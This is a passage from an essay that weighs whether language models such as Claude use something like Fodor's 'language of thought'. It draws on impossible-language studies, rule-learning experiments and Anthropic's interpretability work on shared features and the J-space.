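Model size matters too. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on matching unaltered English.

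| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Put a marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Use a fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Shuffle at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

In the largest model, the gap almost disappears for the marker rule, the clearest example of a rule that counts words. Llama even did slightly better on fully reversed English than on ordinary English. Reversal is a fair test because a sentence has the same overall probability read from either end, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. Random shuffling isn't a fair test because it destroys information that any learner would need.

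However, Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered English. Similarly, a person fluent in English can learn to read it backwards, as a kind of code. The experiment therefore shows that large models adapt easily to impossible languages, but not that they would learn one from scratch as easily as they would learn English.

The evidence so far suggests that models mildly prefer some properties of human languages but have nothing like the strict limits of universal grammar. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest languages in these studies disrupt patterns among nearby words, which fits a general preference for locality.

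Evidence on what people can learn is limited. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that one of the main studies, from 1993, followed a single person. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues taught people real and impossible versions of Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues use it as evidence that only impossible rules inhibit a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the impossible version about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

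Both could be right if people can learn impossible rules, but with different parts of the brain from those they use for real languages. In that case, a model's speed at learning an impossible language would be weak evidence of whether it resembles a human learner. A better test would be to check whether the model processes that language with the same features and circuits it uses for real ones.

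## Is it mentalese?

The phrase "language of thought" combines two claims. The first is that people do not think in English or any other spoken language. The second is that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, which combine into larger wholes according to rules. Mentalese requires both. Someone who thought entirely in pictures would fit the first claim but not the second, and so would not be thinking in mentalese.

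*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Michael Rescorla's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. A person who believes that whales are mammals has a mental sentence containing a symbol for whales and a symbol for mammals. From this and the mental sentence that Moby Dick is a whale, the person can infer that Moby Dick is a mammal. The inference depends on the symbol for whales being an actual part of both starting sentences. Most defenders of the hypothesis also think that mentalese has equivalents of "and", "or", "not", "if", "some" and "all".

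Anthropic's finding bears mainly on the claim that thought is not in a spoken language, since a feature for smallness that works in English, French and Chinese is not specific to any of them. The comparison with mentalese is based on Anthropic's phrase "language of thought", not on a demonstration that Claude's features form sentences.

### Fodor's arguments

Fodor's 1975 argument starts from how people learn concepts. Suppose a child learns a new word, "wudsy", by guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against examples. To guess that it means "blue or small", the child must already be able to think about blueness and smallness and join them with "or". The child therefore needs a language in which to frame the guess. For a child learning a first language, that can't be English, so Fodor concluded that it must be an inner one. He also concluded that basic concepts must be innate.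 If all concept learning works this way, nobody can learn a basic concept, because framing the right guess would already require having it.

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added the argument from systematicity. Anyone who can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann". This is easy to explain if the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements. If the thoughts were patterns with no parts in common, a mind could easily be capable of one but not the other.

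They were criticizing the neural networks of the time. They argued that a network that isn't systematic is a poor model of the mind, and that a systematic network implements a system of symbols, which explains why it is systematic. On this view, Claude could use mentalese even if nothing in its wiring looked like a sentence, just as a computer can run a spreadsheet even though nothing in its chip looks like one.

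### Six marks and one adjective

*The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) made the hypothesis easier to test by listing six properties that tend to occur together in language-like thought, though a particular language of thought may lack some of them. The table applies the list to the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to find the opposite of "small".

| Property | What it requires | Antonym circuit |
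|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts that can come and go independently | Mostly present |
| Role-filler independence | A symbol that stays the same when its role changes | Hardly tested |
| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate that applies to something and makes a true or false claim | Half present |
| Logical operators | Symbols such as "not" and "if" | No evidence |
| Inferential promiscuity | Automatic steps that depend on the form of thoughts, whatever their subject | Weak evidence |
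| Abstract content | Symbols for things that are hard to picture | Present |

The circuit most resembles mentalese in having separable constituents. In a picture of a red dog, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape, so nobody can remove the redness and leave the dog. In Claude, researchers replaced the concept of smallness with heat, and the request for an antonym still worked. But these constituents were groups of features the researchers assembled by hand and could turn up or down by degrees, whereas a symbol is normally either present or absent. The circuit also handles an abstract idea, oppositeness, though this is less impressive in a system trained on words than in one trained on images.

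The operation and the operand can be swapped separately, so the circuit looks like a function applied to an argument, as in opposite(small) = large and opposite(hot) = cold. But applying a predicate to an argument should produce a claim, such as "pigs fly", and this function produces only a word. An antonym also differs from a negation, because "not small" includes medium-sized things, which "large" excludes, and a logical "not" can apply to a whole sentence. The same operation works on both "small" and "hot", which suggests a general procedure, but these pairs are so familiar that learned associations might give the same answers.

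The biggest gap in the evidence concerns structure. A prompt about the opposite of one adjective can't show whether Claude keeps track of who did what to whom, or whether it can handle nesting. "The opposite of the opposite of small" would have been a better test of nesting, because Claude would have to find an opposite and then find the opposite of that.

It is also unclear whether Claude has one symbol for largeness or two. In the French graph, the smallness features respond to a word that Claude reads, while the largeness features help it choose a word to write. If reading "large" and writing "large" involved different features, neither set would be a good candidate for the single symbol for largeness.

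Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the J-space, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers some evidence on this from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified the activity for "France" by its tendency to make the model say "France", then swapped it for the activity for "China" in prompts where the model had only read the word. The same swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Reading and saying a word therefore seem to share a pattern that several operations can use, as they would with a symbol. But even the stronger swap failed almost half the time. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space,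 so the method may have missed the pattern the model was using.

### Who did what to whom

"Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" involve the same three concepts, so a list of active concepts is the same for both. The J-space is such a list, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it shows that the model is using those concepts but not how it connects them.

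Other evidence on this point is mixed. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cites a 2023 study suggesting that models like Claude do not use variable binding, meaning a placeholder, such as "the one who loves", that any name can fill. It also cites 2024 work that found only limited systematicity. Both are old by the standards of the field.

Bogdan and Lindsey, whose work the J-space paper describes, found that models can store the same information about a person in different "slots", depending on whether the text is currently about that person or mentioned them earlier. Only information in the slot for the current person is available when someone asks the model about it directly. Slots could help a model keep Ann and Bob apart, and they somewhat resemble roles. But the information takes a different format in each slot, whereas a mentalese symbol for Ann should be the same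 whether Ann loves Bob or Bob loves Ann.

### Learning logical rules

There is better evidence that models have something like logical concepts. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task that earlier researchers had given to people. The learner sees a few objects, such as a medium blue rectangle and a small green circle, and judges which of them are "wudsy". The learner then gets the right answers and moves on to the next set. Of the 112 rules for what counts as "wudsy", 34 needed only simple logical terms, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 needed quantifiers, the logical equivalents of "some" and "all", as in "the same colour as another object".

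On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 99 per cent of the time for the simpler rules and people were right 93 per cent of the time. For the quantifier rules, GPT-4 was right 74 per cent of the time and people 79 per cent.

A model could get the right answers in a way unlike people, so Loo and colleagues also compared answers object by object. They trained another model, Gemma 7B, on people's responses, including the mistakes, and tested it on new sequences of objects. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in people's responses, a closer match than the best symbolic model achieved. The symbolic model has built-in logical concepts and searches for combinations of them that fit the examples. A copy of Gemma trained on the correct answers made fewer errors but accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation, so the match was not simply a result of learning the rules.

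When the researchers left 20 rules out of Gemma's training, it still matched people about as well on those rules. But the training did not help with rules about the majority or minority colour, which used concepts that none of the training rules contained. This suggests the training mostly changed how Gemma used logical concepts it already had.

GPT-4's descriptions of the rules give less support to mentalese. They agreed with its judgements 96 per cent of the time, so they were probably not made up after the fact. But its final description was equivalent to the true rule for only 44 per cent of the simpler rules and none of the quantifier rules. The symbolic model managed 82 per cent on the simpler rules. When the rule was "the same colour as another object", GPT-4 gave a long list that began with large circles and medium triangles. The study is therefore decent evidence that models can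 use something like "and", "or" and "not", but not that they can use "some" and "all". GPT-4 and Gemma 7B are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to current models.

A model like Gemma could in principle implement a symbolic system, since researchers showed in 1943 that simple artificial neurons can act as logic gates. Loo and colleagues doubt that language models merely implement the symbolic model they tested, because Gemma fits people's behaviour better than that model does and GPT-4 describes different rules. But they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the difference lies in the basic concepts or in how the models search for a rule. Even if the language models don't implement that symbolic model, they could implement another.

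This makes the implementation reply hard to refute, but also nearly empty until someone specifies the symbols and the rules. Researchers could then look inside a model for parts that stay the same in different roles and whose arrangement determines what the model does next.

### Inference or association?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In association, one idea brings up another, as "Paris" brings up "France", without the first being a reason for the second. They distinguish association from inference by how the link can be changed. An inference should respond to reasons. But if someone eats a dish and then gets sick, the smell may still make them queasy after they learn that the dish was not to blame. Reasons do not break this association, but smelling the dish many times without getting sick might, and so might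 pairing it with something pleasant.

The paper then considers the ways to change a model's behaviour. Training a model on more text weakens links that the new text does not support, much as repeated harmless exposure does. Training it with human ratings attaches rewards and penalties to its responses. Conversation is the obvious counterexample, since a user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas and the model will stop calling it the capital of Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

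Much of the argument depends on that reply, and it looks weak. People can reason from something they have just read even if they forget it by tomorrow, so it seems arbitrary to deny that a model can hold a belief temporarily. In one J-space experiment, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The temporary activity worked like a premise, even though the weights stayed the same. Admittedly, the step from "ant" to "6" could be an association.

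The paper also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that a mind could contain mental sentences and still move between them by association. A system thinks in mentalese only if the structure of its sentences determines how it moves from one to the next, and neither the antonym swaps nor the J-space swaps test this.

### Can a network learn basic concepts?

If features count as concepts, Claude has basic concepts that were not innate, since all its features developed during training. It also acquired them without forming hypotheses in an inner language. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction error, and the features develop as a by-product. Fodor's argument depends on concepts being learnable only by forming and testing hypotheses, and training seems to be another way to learn them.

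A defender of Fodor could deny that features are concepts. Fodor also allowed that experience might trigger a concept without the person learning it, as a bump on the head might. But training responds to evidence about what works, so it is much more like learning than this kind of triggering.

The "wudsy" experiment fits Fodor's account of how people learn new rules. As Loo and colleagues note, the models were presumably combining concepts they already had, not learning "or" and "wudsy" at the same time. Training on text is one possible source of those earlier concepts. But the text was written by people who already had them, so this does not show that a child could learn them without any innate concepts.

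Fodor's mentalese exists before a child learns a first language and makes that learning possible. Claude, by contrast, developed its shared features by learning from text in dozens of languages.

### Thinking in words

Daniel Rothschild gives language an even larger role in *Language and Thought* (2024), arguing that natural language makes general reasoning practical for AI because it leaves out so much detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes a couple of hundred bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The message leaves far less to predict and still contains the part that matters. Rothschild points out that systems trained without language can recognise faces or play Go, but that only systems trained on language reason well across many subjects. This could partly be because text records so much human reasoning. Rothschild accepts that a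 system trained only on video would refute the claim if its continuations showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims.

Rothschild's evidence concerns what models learn from, but a model could learn from language and reason in some other code. The J-space experiments test the internal code more directly. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the activity for the word "Spanish" with that for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. However, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. This suggests that the activity for the word "Spanish" controlled what the model concluded about the language, but not which language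 it wrote in.

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it matters a great deal for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed it heavily, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it translated badly and failed nearly all two-step questions. Much of the activity outside the J-space seems to handle grammar and other routine work.

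The activity that matters most for Claude's multi-step reasoning is tied to ordinary words, sometimes English ones even when the conversation is in Chinese, which fits Rothschild's view better than Fodor's. However, the method could not have found a symbol that doesn't correspond to any word, and the researchers think it captures the model's workspace only approximately. So far they have found something more like a vocabulary than a language, because nobody has shown that it has a grammar.

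The researchers suggest that the J-space may consist of words because producing words is the only way a language model can act. If so, the J-space of a model that also generates images might develop a visual part. Fodor's theory, by contrast, gives no reason to expect mentalese to change with what the thinker can produce.
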